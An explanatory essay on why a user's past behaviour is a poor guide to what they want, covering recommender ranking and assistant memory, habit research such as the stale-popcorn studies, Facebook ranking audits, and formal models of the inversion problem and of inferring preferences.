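# When past behaviour is a poor guide to what a user wants

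## How does a system predict what a user wants from past behaviour?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Recommenders order the posts in a social feed, the films on a streaming service's front page and the products in an online shop. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace them back to programs of the 1990s and say the most obvious difference from a search engine is that a recommender can suggest something without a query. It uses a record of what the user did before instead.

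AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, have begun to keep such records too. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts generative AI among recommenders, along with social media, online retail and navigation services. Assistants and other recommenders differ a good deal internally, but both depend on habit-based prediction, which means guessing what a user wants now from the record of what they did before.

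### From a click to a ranked list

Suppose that Ruth uses X (formerly Twitter), which has published much of its recommendation code, so outsiders can see how it works more closely than on most platforms. Yesterday she liked two posts about cycling, kept a thread about a local election open for several minutes, sent an annoyed reply to a stranger and scrolled past a hundred other posts. Most of this is implicit feedback, which Schnabel (2020) defines as what a system collects passively by recording clicks, hovering and scrolling. Explicit feedback requires people to rate or label something. Implicit feedback spares Ruth that effort, but she has little control over which of her actions the system records. Stray and colleagues say that there is many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than data from surveys or paid annotation.

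Ruth has never seen most of the posts that X could show her, so X has no direct record of how she responds to them. Collaborative filtering instead uses the behaviour of other people. If many users who liked the same cycling posts as Ruth also liked a post on repairing brakes, the system predicts that she will like it too. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), this method assumes that people with similar behaviour or backgrounds have similar preferences.

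*Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) describes a version that Hu and colleagues designed for implicit feedback. The method starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where each entry x is the number of times the user clicked the item. It converts each x into a value w, which is 1 if the user ever clicked the item and 0 otherwise, and a confidence c = 1 + βx, where the designer chooses β. With β = 1, a page that Ruth opened six times has w = 1 and c = 7, a page she opened once has w = 1 and c = 2, and a page she never opened has w = 0 and c = 1.

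The algorithm then assigns a short list of numbers to each user (u) and to each item (v). It adjusts these lists to minimise the sum of c × (w − u·v)² over the whole table, plus a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting. To compute u·v, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Users with similar clicks end up with similar lists, so u·v gives a score even for items that Ruth has never encountered. Treating a click as a preference and a blank as weak evidence of no preference is an interpretive choice. *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering with Implicit Feedback* (2021) states that knowing somebody watched a film tells us nothing about whether they liked it.

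Large platforms usually use this kind of calculation for a first cut, called candidate generation, which reduces a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts per request, some from accounts the user follows and the rest through models of the user's interests. In the newer version that X (2026) documents, one neural network converts Ruth's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system then multiplies Ruth's list by each post's list, as in the earlier calculation, and keeps the posts with the highest product.

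A second model then ranks the candidates by predicted engagement, meaning the measured responses it expects, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies or purchases. According to *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), short-video services rank by expected watch time or completion, along with other responses. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions for every post. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight for that action. Most of the weights are positive, but actions such as muting or blocking the author or reporting the post have negative weights.

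The ranking depends on the weights as well as the probabilities. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that in 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, the model gives Ruth a 20% chance of liking one post, 2% of reposting it and 1% of replying, for a score of 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255. For a second post the chances are 2%, 1% and 2%, for a score of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post ranks higher, even though she is ten times less likely to like it. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the scores become 0.17 and 0.12, and the first post ranks higher with the same predictions about Ruth. Li and Gao rightly distinguish forecasting her reactions from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Outsiders could not always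 inspect that judgment. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights, all with a default of zero, but not the values used in production.

As a last step, many systems adjust the list for variety. X, for example, lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed. Ruth then sees the list from the top, and the system logs her responses. On her next visit, the model uses them as part of her history. When engineers retrain the model, they fit it to a log that now includes her reactions to its earlier selections. This cycle, in which recommendations shape the behaviour used to generate later recommendations, is the feedback loop. Stray and colleagues note that most deployed recommenders are also "myopic", meaning that they rank items only by the user's predicted immediate response to the next set.

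### What an assistant stores

An assistant uses memory in place of the log that a feed-ranking system uses. This memory stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations for use in later ones. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025), a survey, lists ChatGPT Memory as a commercial example and divides the memory process into construction, management, retrieval and usage.

*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a research system that follows these steps. Suppose Ruth mentions, while asking about a training plan, that she has stopped eating dairy. A language model reads the conversation and writes short, single statements about her demographic details, preferences, plans and past events. After later conversations, it adds new facts and updates old ones where necessary. Once fifty new facts have accumulated since the last merge, the system groups those that are close in meaning and time, and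 a language model rewrites each group as one fact. When Ruth asks for a dinner recipe, the system converts her request into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), compares it with the embeddings of the stored facts and retrieves the nearest. An assistant of this kind then adds those facts to the model's context, the text it receives with the question. None of this requires retraining the model, which would answer another user differently because its context would contain different facts.

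Different instructions for extracting facts would produce different profiles of a user from the same conversations. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces a set of these instructions for Mem0, an open-source memory framework. They ask for the person's name, specific dates, emotional states and future plans, favour specific details over general statements, and tell the model to use the user's messages and ignore the assistant's. *ContextFact* (2026) proposes storing each fact with context that explains it, such as the reason behind it or its outcome, even when the user mentioned that context several turns away.

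A recommender's log consists mostly of actions, whereas many entries in an assistant's memory began as something the user said. This is often an advantage, but the user said it in the past about a particular matter, so applying it to a new request is still an extrapolation.

### Three senses of preference

So far "preference" has had several meanings. One is revealed preference, the preference we attribute to a person on the assumption that they choose what they want. The idea comes from economics, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) words the definition slightly differently, as the preferences that best explain what the user does. If Ruth watches videos of bicycle crashes at midnight, her revealed preference is for such videos.

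A user's stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. For example, she might tell a survey that she would like to see less of a certain kind of video. But people misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

A user's reflective preference is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes a similar idea when it envisions recommenders that optimize for "informed and deliberative preferences". Neither behaviour nor a survey answer measures reflective preference perfectly. It may not even exist before anyone asks about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new situations people form preferences by reflecting and seldom have them ready beforehand.

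A recommender's prediction that a user will click is easy to check against the log, but the log doesn't record whether the user wanted what they clicked. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give the standard examples in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*: a user may reply because they are angry, click to find out more, or watch because they are tempted. They treat behaviour as some evidence of what a user values, with some kinds better than others. An explicit like, for example, is stronger evidence than a click.

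The field often scores its methods on how well they predict behaviour, which makes it easy to lose sight of whether they identify what people want. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, industry largely abandoned systems that used people's ratings because ratings were worse than past behaviour at predicting what people would do. That is a sound reason if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show which source was closer to what people wanted. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and dispute the usual justification of recommenders, which is that they benefit users by estimating and satisfying their preferences.

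### Why it often works, and where it can fail

A record of past behaviour can still predict routine choices well. Ruth has bought coffee, bread, bananas and oat milk every week for forty weeks, and an app that adds these four to her basket before she opens it will be right nearly every time. Her needs recur at about the same interval, she chose and paid for each item over alternatives, and she has tried them all and had every chance to switch. If the app gets one wrong, she can delete it in a second. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is otherwise sceptical of revealed preference as a guide for AI, but it accepts that revealed preference gives reliable information about choices people meet in real life, and a weekly grocery order is a very familiar one.

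Asking a user what she wants may well work less well than observing her choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Participants also misjudged the two methods, often picking the less accurate one. The experiment measured only how well each method predicted preferences, so it supports using behaviour to make forecasts but does not settle what people would endorse on reflection, though this difference hardly matters for purchases like bread and bananas.

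It begins to matter when one of the conditions behind the grocery case gives way. The record and the want can part in four ways:

1. The behaviour was never a preference. Ruth may reorder the same biscuits out of habit, in the psychologist's sense of a learned response that a familiar setting triggers with little influence from what she currently wants.
2. The system shaped the record. If the app puts one brand of coffee at the top of the screen every week, her purchases partly reflect the placement, and the app then learns from them as though they reflected only her taste.
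3. The want has changed. Ruth gave up dairy in the spring, but two years of yoghurt still dominate her history, or an assistant still holds the stale memory that she likes it.
4. The preference held only in another situation. She bought gluten-free flour for a visiting friend, and an assistant that stores "Ruth bakes gluten-free" and applies it to every later recipe commits over-personalization: it uses stored information where it is irrelevant or works against the present request.

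## Why do people repeat what they no longer want?

Ruth started buying a certain brand of biscuit because she liked it. Every Sunday evening for a year, she opened a shopping app and ordered the same packet. Then she went off them. She now throws most of the packets away, but she still orders them every Sunday evening. Her order history shows more than fifty purchases and no sign that her taste changed. Psychologists have studied this kind of persistence for decades, first in rats and later in people, and their findings help us judge how much we can learn about what a person wants from a long record of repetition.

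### How a setting comes to trigger a response

*Habit in Personality and Social Psychology* (Wood, 2023) describes habits as "implicit context–response associations" in memory. These associations grow out of ordinary, purposeful behaviour. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) says that people automatically repeat what a context has often rewarded. At first Ruth taps the packet because she wants biscuits. With repetition, she comes to associate the tap with whatever regularly comes just before it, such as the hour, the sofa, the app's opening screen or the bread she has just added to the basket. Eventually those cues alone bring the tap to mind, and she may tap without asking herself whether she wants the biscuits.

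*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment in which habitual runners were shown words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly to notice. The idea of running then came to mind more readily. Words for the runners' goals had no such effect.

Habits can also serve what people want. Wood argues that habits and goals guide behaviour together and that people rely on habits to reach long-term goals, and calls the view that the two are opposed outdated. Ruth's weekly coffee order is probably as habitual as her biscuit order, but she wants the coffee, and the two purchases look the same in the log.

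It is less clear how much repetition a habit needs. *How Do Habits Form?* reports a three-year experiment in which researchers each year randomly varied the incentives for 4,799 university employees to attend a health screening. Completing a first screening raised later attendance by 32 to 36 percentage points, roughly doubling it, while a second had no detectable further effect. This counts against the idea that every repetition strengthens a habit a little more. But a yearly appointment is very different from Ruth's Sunday tap. People may also have come back because they wanted to, having learned from the first visit that screening was quick and useful.

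### Making the reward worse

A habit and a preference can produce the same action, so watching the action more closely won't show which one caused it. Animal researchers solved this with the devaluation test, in which they make the reward worse and check whether the behaviour continues.

In the standard version of this experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the rat stop wanting the food, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with a toxin that makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat can't taste the food and learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Its behaviour therefore depends only on what it had already learned. After moderate training, rats press less once they no longer want the food, which means that its value still guides them. After extensive training, they keep pressing.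 Experimenters take this persistence as the mark of a habit, although some recent work with rats has produced conflicting results.

The test has a poor record in human laboratories. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) turned an action into a habit by overtraining people on it, but two studies with larger samples, reported by de Wit and colleagues (2018), did not reproduce the finding. In *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, Schwabe and Wolf (2010) made the related claim that stress after learning pushes people towards habit. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat that study, by Buabang and colleagues (2023), and records it as a failure.

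Perhaps a few hours in a laboratory can't build anything like a habit formed over several years. Field experiments avoid that problem by starting with habits people already have.

### Stale popcorn in a cinema

Neal, Wood, Wu and Kurlander ran the devaluation test in a campus cinema. They recruited 98 people just before a film and told them that the study was about personality and taste in films. Each person received a bottle of water and a box of about 62 grams of popcorn, randomly assigned to be either an hour or seven days old. The participants sat well apart and watched 15 minutes of trailers, and then the researchers collected and weighed the leftover popcorn. Afterwards the participants rated the popcorn and reported how often they had eaten popcorn at the cinema, which served as the measure of habit strength. Another 60 people, recruited through flyers, went through the same procedure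 in a campus meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers.

People with strong habits did not like the stale popcorn any more than others did. The cinema participants rated it 2.60 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for the fresh popcorn, and the gap did not vary detectably with habit strength.

A second study tested all 89 participants in a cinema and disrupted how some of them ate. The researchers built a popcorn box with a handle on one side, so that participants held it with one hand and ate with the other. The hand used to hold the box depended on the session, so some people ate with their usual hand and others with their non-dominant hand.

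The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale. Standard errors are in brackets. Estimates within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance. "Weak" and "strong" habits are one standard deviation below and above the average strength.

| Habit strength | Study 1: cinema | Study 1: meeting room | Study 2: usual hand | Study 2: other hand |
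|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30.0 (7.0) | −11.2 (6.0) | −11.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |
| Moderate | −19.9 (4.0) | −17.2 (4.2) | −1.4 (3.1) | −6.4 (3.2) |
| Strong | −9.7 (6.9) | −23.2 (7.7) | +8.8 (5.7) | −12.9 (6.8) |

In the cinema, people with weak habits ate much less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, and the difference of 9.7 points was not statistically significant (p = .162). In the meeting room, people with equally strong cinema habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Eating with the non-dominant hand had a similar effect to eating in the meeting room. A quiz about the trailers gave no sign that switching hands worked by drawing people's attention to the food.

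Study 1 is too imprecise to show that habitual eaters ate "equal amounts" of stale and fresh popcorn, the wording used in the paper's abstract. The standard error is 6.9, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 points less of the stale popcorn to 4 points more. That range includes both zero and the difference the researchers found in the meeting room.

The main statistical test, of whether habit strength changed the effect of staleness differently in the two rooms, gave p = .043, which only just passes the usual threshold. More of the change between the rooms came from people with weak habits (19 points) than from those with strong ones (13 points), although the theory doesn't explain why a meeting room should make occasional popcorn eaters more tolerant of stale popcorn. The 13-point change is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Study 2 gives stronger evidence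 of a change in people with strong habits, whose figure moved by 22 points, about 2.5 standard errors, when they changed hands. Oddly, though, people with weak habits in that study ate as much stale popcorn as fresh with the clumsy hand. The researchers suggest that these people were eating so little that staleness could hardly reduce it.

The design had weaknesses too. In Study 1, the researchers assigned the popcorn at random but not the room, so one condition contained people who had chosen to go to a film that evening and the other contained people who had answered a flyer. They measured habit with a single question, which participants answered after eating. When the researchers allowed for how much each person liked the popcorn, the main result weakened to p = .07 in the first study and p = .13 in the second.

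The researchers' interpretation of the clumsy hand also depends on a questionable assumption, that disrupting how smoothly people perform an action brings the choice to act back under deliberate control. In *Two facets of automaticity*, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty distinguish how automatically people perform an action from how automatically they select it, and find that the two are inversely related. If they are right, making someone's hand movements clumsy need not make her decision to eat any less habitual, and the result of Study 2 would need another explanation.

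Neal and colleagues adapted their stale popcorn procedure from an experiment by Brian Wansink and Junyong Kim. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *How the Media Frame News Stories About Retractions of Scientific Findings* lists that experiment among Wansink's retracted papers, and reports that Cornell University found in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. The retraction does not affect Neal and colleagues' results, because they gathered their own data, but it removes what would have been independent support from a very similar study.

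Together, the two studies are decent evidence that a familiar setting can keep some people eating food they dislike. They involved 247 people and one snack, and they can't show what share of everyday behaviour works this way.

### When the past predicts better than the intention

If habits run with little help from current wants, then people's intentions should predict habitual behaviour poorly, and how often they did it before should predict it well. Ouellette and Wood (1998) reported this pattern. Neal and colleagues review this and later work on behaviours from bus travel to fast food and exercise. They report that attitudes and intentions predicted what people would do when the behaviour was not habitual, but had limited power to predict strong habits. The pattern held only for actions that people had performed both often and in a stable setting.

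Suppose Ruth intends to sell her piano and to stop ordering a takeaway on Fridays. She has never sold a piano, so her intention is the best available guide to whether she will. But she has ordered a takeaway nearly every Friday for two years, so a prediction about this Friday should ignore what she says and rely on her habit.

Companies found that past behaviour predicts what people will do better than their ratings do. For habitual behaviour, this should happen even if every rating is accurate, because the behaviour itself has drifted away from what the person wants. A model can therefore forecast Ruth's Friday takeaway almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether she would like to be offered one. This is a case of the inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring from behaviour the mental state that helped cause it. But accurate prediction from past behaviour does not prove that a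 habit is at work, because people with stable tastes also repeat themselves. A study that only correlates past and future behaviour will have trouble telling them apart from people acting out of habit.

A change of setting helps to separate the two explanations, because a taste should persist in a new place while a habit should weaken when its cues disappear. Wood, Tam and Witt (2005) and Verplanken and colleagues (2008) studied people whose surroundings had changed in the ordinary course of life. Neal and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people kept up their habits with little influence from their goals while they lived in the same place, but seemed free to act on their goals after moving somewhere without the old cues.

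These are natural changes, not experiments, and a move alters more than cues. A commuter who starts taking the bus may have broken a driving habit, or she may live nearer to a bus stop. People also choose when to move, sometimes because they want to live differently. But the finding fits with the strong-habit cinema-goers who left their stale popcorn uneaten in the meeting room. It also suggests that habit-based predictions from a log collected in one setting may be very accurate until the setting changes, and then fail for exactly the behaviour that looked most regular. Ruth's move to a new flat might cause this, and so might an app redesign that puts the biscuits somewhere else.

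### Hasty choices on Facebook

Much of the behaviour a social platform records takes less thought than a grocery order. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when an algorithm learns from choices that people make quickly and with little attention. Such choices need not be habits, since a habit requires repetition in a familiar setting and people can make snap decisions about things they have never seen before. But in both cases, people may act differently from how they would if they thought about it.

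Agan and colleagues focus on the tendency to favour people in one's own group. In their model, a user's chance of engaging with a post depends on u, the post's value to her. If the post comes from outside her group, a bias b reduces that value to u × (1 − b), and b is larger when she chooses quickly. Suppose two posts, one from Ruth's group and one from outside it, are both worth u = 1 to her. She would have a 73% chance of engaging with the first. Her chance of engaging with the second would be 71% if b is 0.1, as it might be when she chooses carefully, and 65% if haste raises b to 0.4. An algorithm that ranks by engagement would place the second post lower, and lower still if it had learned from her hasty choices.

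The model treats slower choices as the better guide to preference, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody can be certain of a person's "true" preferences. A hasty like is not necessarily mistaken, because quick reactions may be better informed than the model implies. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, argue that automatic evaluations draw on the accurate but demanding computation that theorists usually attribute only to deliberate thought.

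To test the effect of haste directly, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people online to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled a race and a gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a calm clock display, while others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a countdown in milliseconds. Without time pressure, people chose a film 0.9 percentage points more often when the recommender shared their race or gender. Time pressure widened that gap by a statistically significant 2.1 points.

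A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the result. Time pressure changed the gap by −0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers also trained ranking algorithms on the choices from each experiment, and both times the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured own-group recommendations more than the one trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the first algorithm ranked them 3.3 positions above the others, compared with 1.9 for the second. The researchers argue that an algorithm averages over similar cases, which reveals a bias that noise hides in the raw choices. That can happen, but an algorithm can also pick up a chance pattern in its training data and apply it consistently to everyone. Consistent rankings from a single trained algorithm therefore don't show that a new group of participants would produce the same bias, and the raw choices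 in the second experiment give little reason to expect it.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in two Facebook algorithms that learn from different kinds of behaviour. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests friends, whom people presumably choose with more care. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, though the difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

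For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over video and rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts. Research assistants noted each post's position and, if a person had written it, the author's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. For the 436 participants who also went through their friend suggestions, the researchers detected no such difference and could rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 positions.

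An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, produced the same contrast. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 positions higher. People You May Know showed no clear difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 positions.

Agan and colleagues call the American gap of about one position in sixty sizable, because own-race posts in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other posts in the next quarter up. This is partly because News Feed tracked users' ratings only loosely. When a user wanted to see a post one standard deviation more, it ranked just 1.7 positions higher.

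The audits show that the two rankings differ, in two countries and along two different social divisions, but the researchers concede that the comparison does not isolate haste as the reason. News Feed ranks posts from people the user already knows, and if her closest friends are mostly of her own race, an algorithm that favours close friends will raise their posts however carefully she behaves. The gap persisted among posts from people outside the user's family, but close friendship could still explain it. The audits also cover only the order of the first 60 items. Either algorithm could have favoured one group earlier, when it selected those items from a much larger pool.

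The participants also answered different questions about the two lists. They rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, which does not measure whether they wanted to be friends. This difference probably does not explain the contrast, since own-race and other suggestions had almost identical average positions (30.4 and 30.3) before any adjustment for familiarity.

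The evidence is weakest for the biased behaviour that News Feed supposedly learned from. Agan and colleagues report that 59.9% of users' recent reactions and comments were on posts by people of their own race, while such posts made up 44.7% of those users most wanted to see. But own-race posts made up 60.1% of all the posts by people that the assistants recorded. If both figures count posts in the same way, users reacted to own-race posts roughly in proportion to how often the feed showed them, which would not be a sign of bias in their reactions.

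Further experiments could give a clearer answer about time pressure. Agan (2025), in a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes two new versions of the film task, each with 1,600 white men. The hurried participants get five minutes in one version and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how short the limit must be to make people choose automatically. Each version can reliably detect an effect of 2.1 percentage points, the same size as in the first experiment, but could easily miss an effect half as large. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

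## Why does better prediction of behaviour not reveal what a user wants?

Ruth's log mixes considered choices with old habits and hasty taps. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that a larger log or a better model would not separate them, because we can predict what people do more accurately without learning more about what they want.

They imagine a "smart pantry", a kitchen cupboard that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer means well and wants owners to enjoy the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends. Ruth buys one. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders a sample of something new that she likes. But Ruth can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them, and she ends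 up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

The pantry's forecasts are correct, since Ruth does eat what it orders. But it wrongly infers how many bags she wants in the house from what she does when one is open.

The name "inversion problem" comes from the natural sciences, where researchers often have to work back from a measurement to its cause. A submarine's sonar measures how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew must know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Timing the echo more precisely would not help if they didn't know the speed. Similarly, inferring what a user wants from a click requires some account of how users' wants lead them to click.

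Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires actually call is a shorter, wider oval. An algorithm trained to predict umpires' calls would learn the oval. Anyone could discover that mistake by checking the rule book, but there is no similar reference for checking what Ruth wants.

### What a click rate leaves out

Suppose Ruth's feed has one free slot and two items that could fill it. Item A explains how pensions work, and she clicks it 20% of the times she sees it. Item B reports a quarrel between two celebrities, and she clicks it 60% of the time. On reflection, she would say that reading A is worth +5 to her and reading B is worth −1. An item she ignores is worth 0.

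Ranking by clicks puts B in the slot, but the expected value to Ruth of showing her A is 0.2 × 5 = +1.0, and of showing her B is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6.

Collecting more clicks would not correct this. The standard error of B's estimated click rate is about 5 percentage points after a hundred showings and 0.05 points after a million. The 60% estimate is then almost exact, but the −1 appears nowhere in the data. A more sophisticated model might detect that Ruth clicks B more often when she is tired, but that would still only describe her clicks.

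Suppose that Omar clicks both items as often as Ruth does, but enjoys celebrity quarrels and values B at +2. For him, B is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per showing and A is worth 1.0, so B is the right choice. Because his logs are identical to Ruth's, any method that uses only the logs must treat them alike, even though they want different things, and will serve one of them badly. To do better, the system needs either another kind of signal or an assumption about how clicks relate to wants.

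The most plentiful behavioural data may also be the least helpful for learning what a user wants. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), this data disproportionately reflects fast, emotional reactions.

A recommender still needs to predict behaviour, because a recommendation's worth depends on both how much the user would value the item and how likely they are to choose it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model people as choosing by a weighted mix of an item's lasting value and its immediate temptation. In this model, recommending the item with the most lasting value can fail because the user may never choose it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. If Ruth would value a film at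 +20 but start it only 1% of the time, showing it to her is worth 0.2, less than the pensions article.

### How a session runs on too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the same mistake in a feed. It assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users, not from greed.

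The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, while system 2 looks ahead. The terms come from psychology, but here they are just labels. A visit by Ruth goes as follows:

1. Before she opens the app, system 2 estimates whether the visit will be worthwhile, allowing for any time that system 1 will waste. She opens it only if the answer is yes.
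2. After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to it, Ruth moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. If the item does not appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether she stays.

Four quantities determine the outcome:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this the content's "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite.
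- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it remains interested.
- W is the value of whatever else Ruth could do in the time one item takes.

On average, system 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and Ruth gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to system 2 and cost her W each. Her expected utility S and the expected number of items T are therefore:

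S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the formula for S gives a negative number, system 2 keeps her away from the app, and both S and T are zero.

In the table's example, only the moreishness changes; v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 throughout, so Ruth wants five items on an average visit.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed (T) | Utility to Ruth (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
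| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items Ruth views but not her utility. As it makes the content more moreish, her engagement nearly triples and then abruptly drops to zero. Her utility starts falling long before that drop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks where the user's utility reaches zero. In this example, the peak is 15 items, at p = 10/11.

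Engagement and utility can also rise together. If the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer without giving less value per item, Ruth stays longer and benefits. Moreish content may also be more valuable. Suppose that v equals 3 + p instead of a fixed 3. As p rises from zero, the average session grows from 5 items to just over 6, and Ruth's utility climbs from 10 to about 11.5. Beyond that, her utility falls while the session keeps growing, to nearly 20 items when her utility reaches zero. An engineer who saw the early improvement and kept raising p would harm Ruth, and the engagement figures would not show it until she quit.

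Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must be more moreish, hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of repair videos gives less value per item, for example, when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. They compare this to a party host, who can safely keep refilling the salad bowl but should be more careful with the crisps.

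The formulas also make the argument from identical logs more exact. Ruth, with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, wants 5 items and drifts through 9 more. If Omar has q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, he wants 10 items and drifts through 4. Both view 14 on average, but his utility is 16 and hers is 1. Their session lengths also have the same distribution, because a session's length is the sum of two random waiting times, and swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of that sum. No one could tell Ruth from Omar by session length, however many sessions were recorded. The value of the content, v, does not appear in the formula for T, so it has no effect on how long people stay, provided they still visit.

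Kleinberg and his co-authors did not fit this theory to data from real users. Its prediction that unhappy users suddenly quit depends on system 2 controlling the decision to open the app. If Ruth opens it out of habit whenever she sits on the sofa, she may keep coming back long after her visits stop being worthwhile. The model leaves out habit formation, which the researchers suggest as a subject for future work.

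### Could a perfect record settle it?

Real platforms record far more than session length, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a perfect record of behaviour would not be enough to work out what a person wants. An observer might know what the person would do in every possible situation and how the world would respond to each action. That observer could already predict everything the person does, so watching them further would add no information.

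They split any explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner is the process that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the observed behaviour.

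Their first result is that any reward function can fit any behaviour. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. So whatever a system does on Ruth's behalf, some set of wants is consistent with everything she has ever done and makes the system fall short of the best course by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Take Ruth, who orders biscuits every Sunday and throws most of them away. All of these fit her behaviour:

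- She wants exactly what she does, including the throwing away, and carries it out perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all and acts mechanically.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of Ruth's behaviour, so each is close to the shortest possible. We can also take a sensible explanation, swap every want for its opposite, and assume that Ruth pursues her wants exactly backwards. This gives the same behaviour from a program of about the same length, so we can't tell from simplicity whether Ruth likes biscuits or hates them.

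Nobody would believe that Ruth hates everything she does, because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want and go wrong in certain familiar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that we cannot learn them from observation alone. People share many of them, which is why friends often agree that someone is acting against her own interests.

The result shows only that we cannot infer wants from behaviour with no assumptions, or with just a preference for simpler explanations. The researchers hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough, and their proofs don't rule this out. The findings about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term that nobody has defined precisely. The researchers also argue, but have not proved, that the explanation we would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones.

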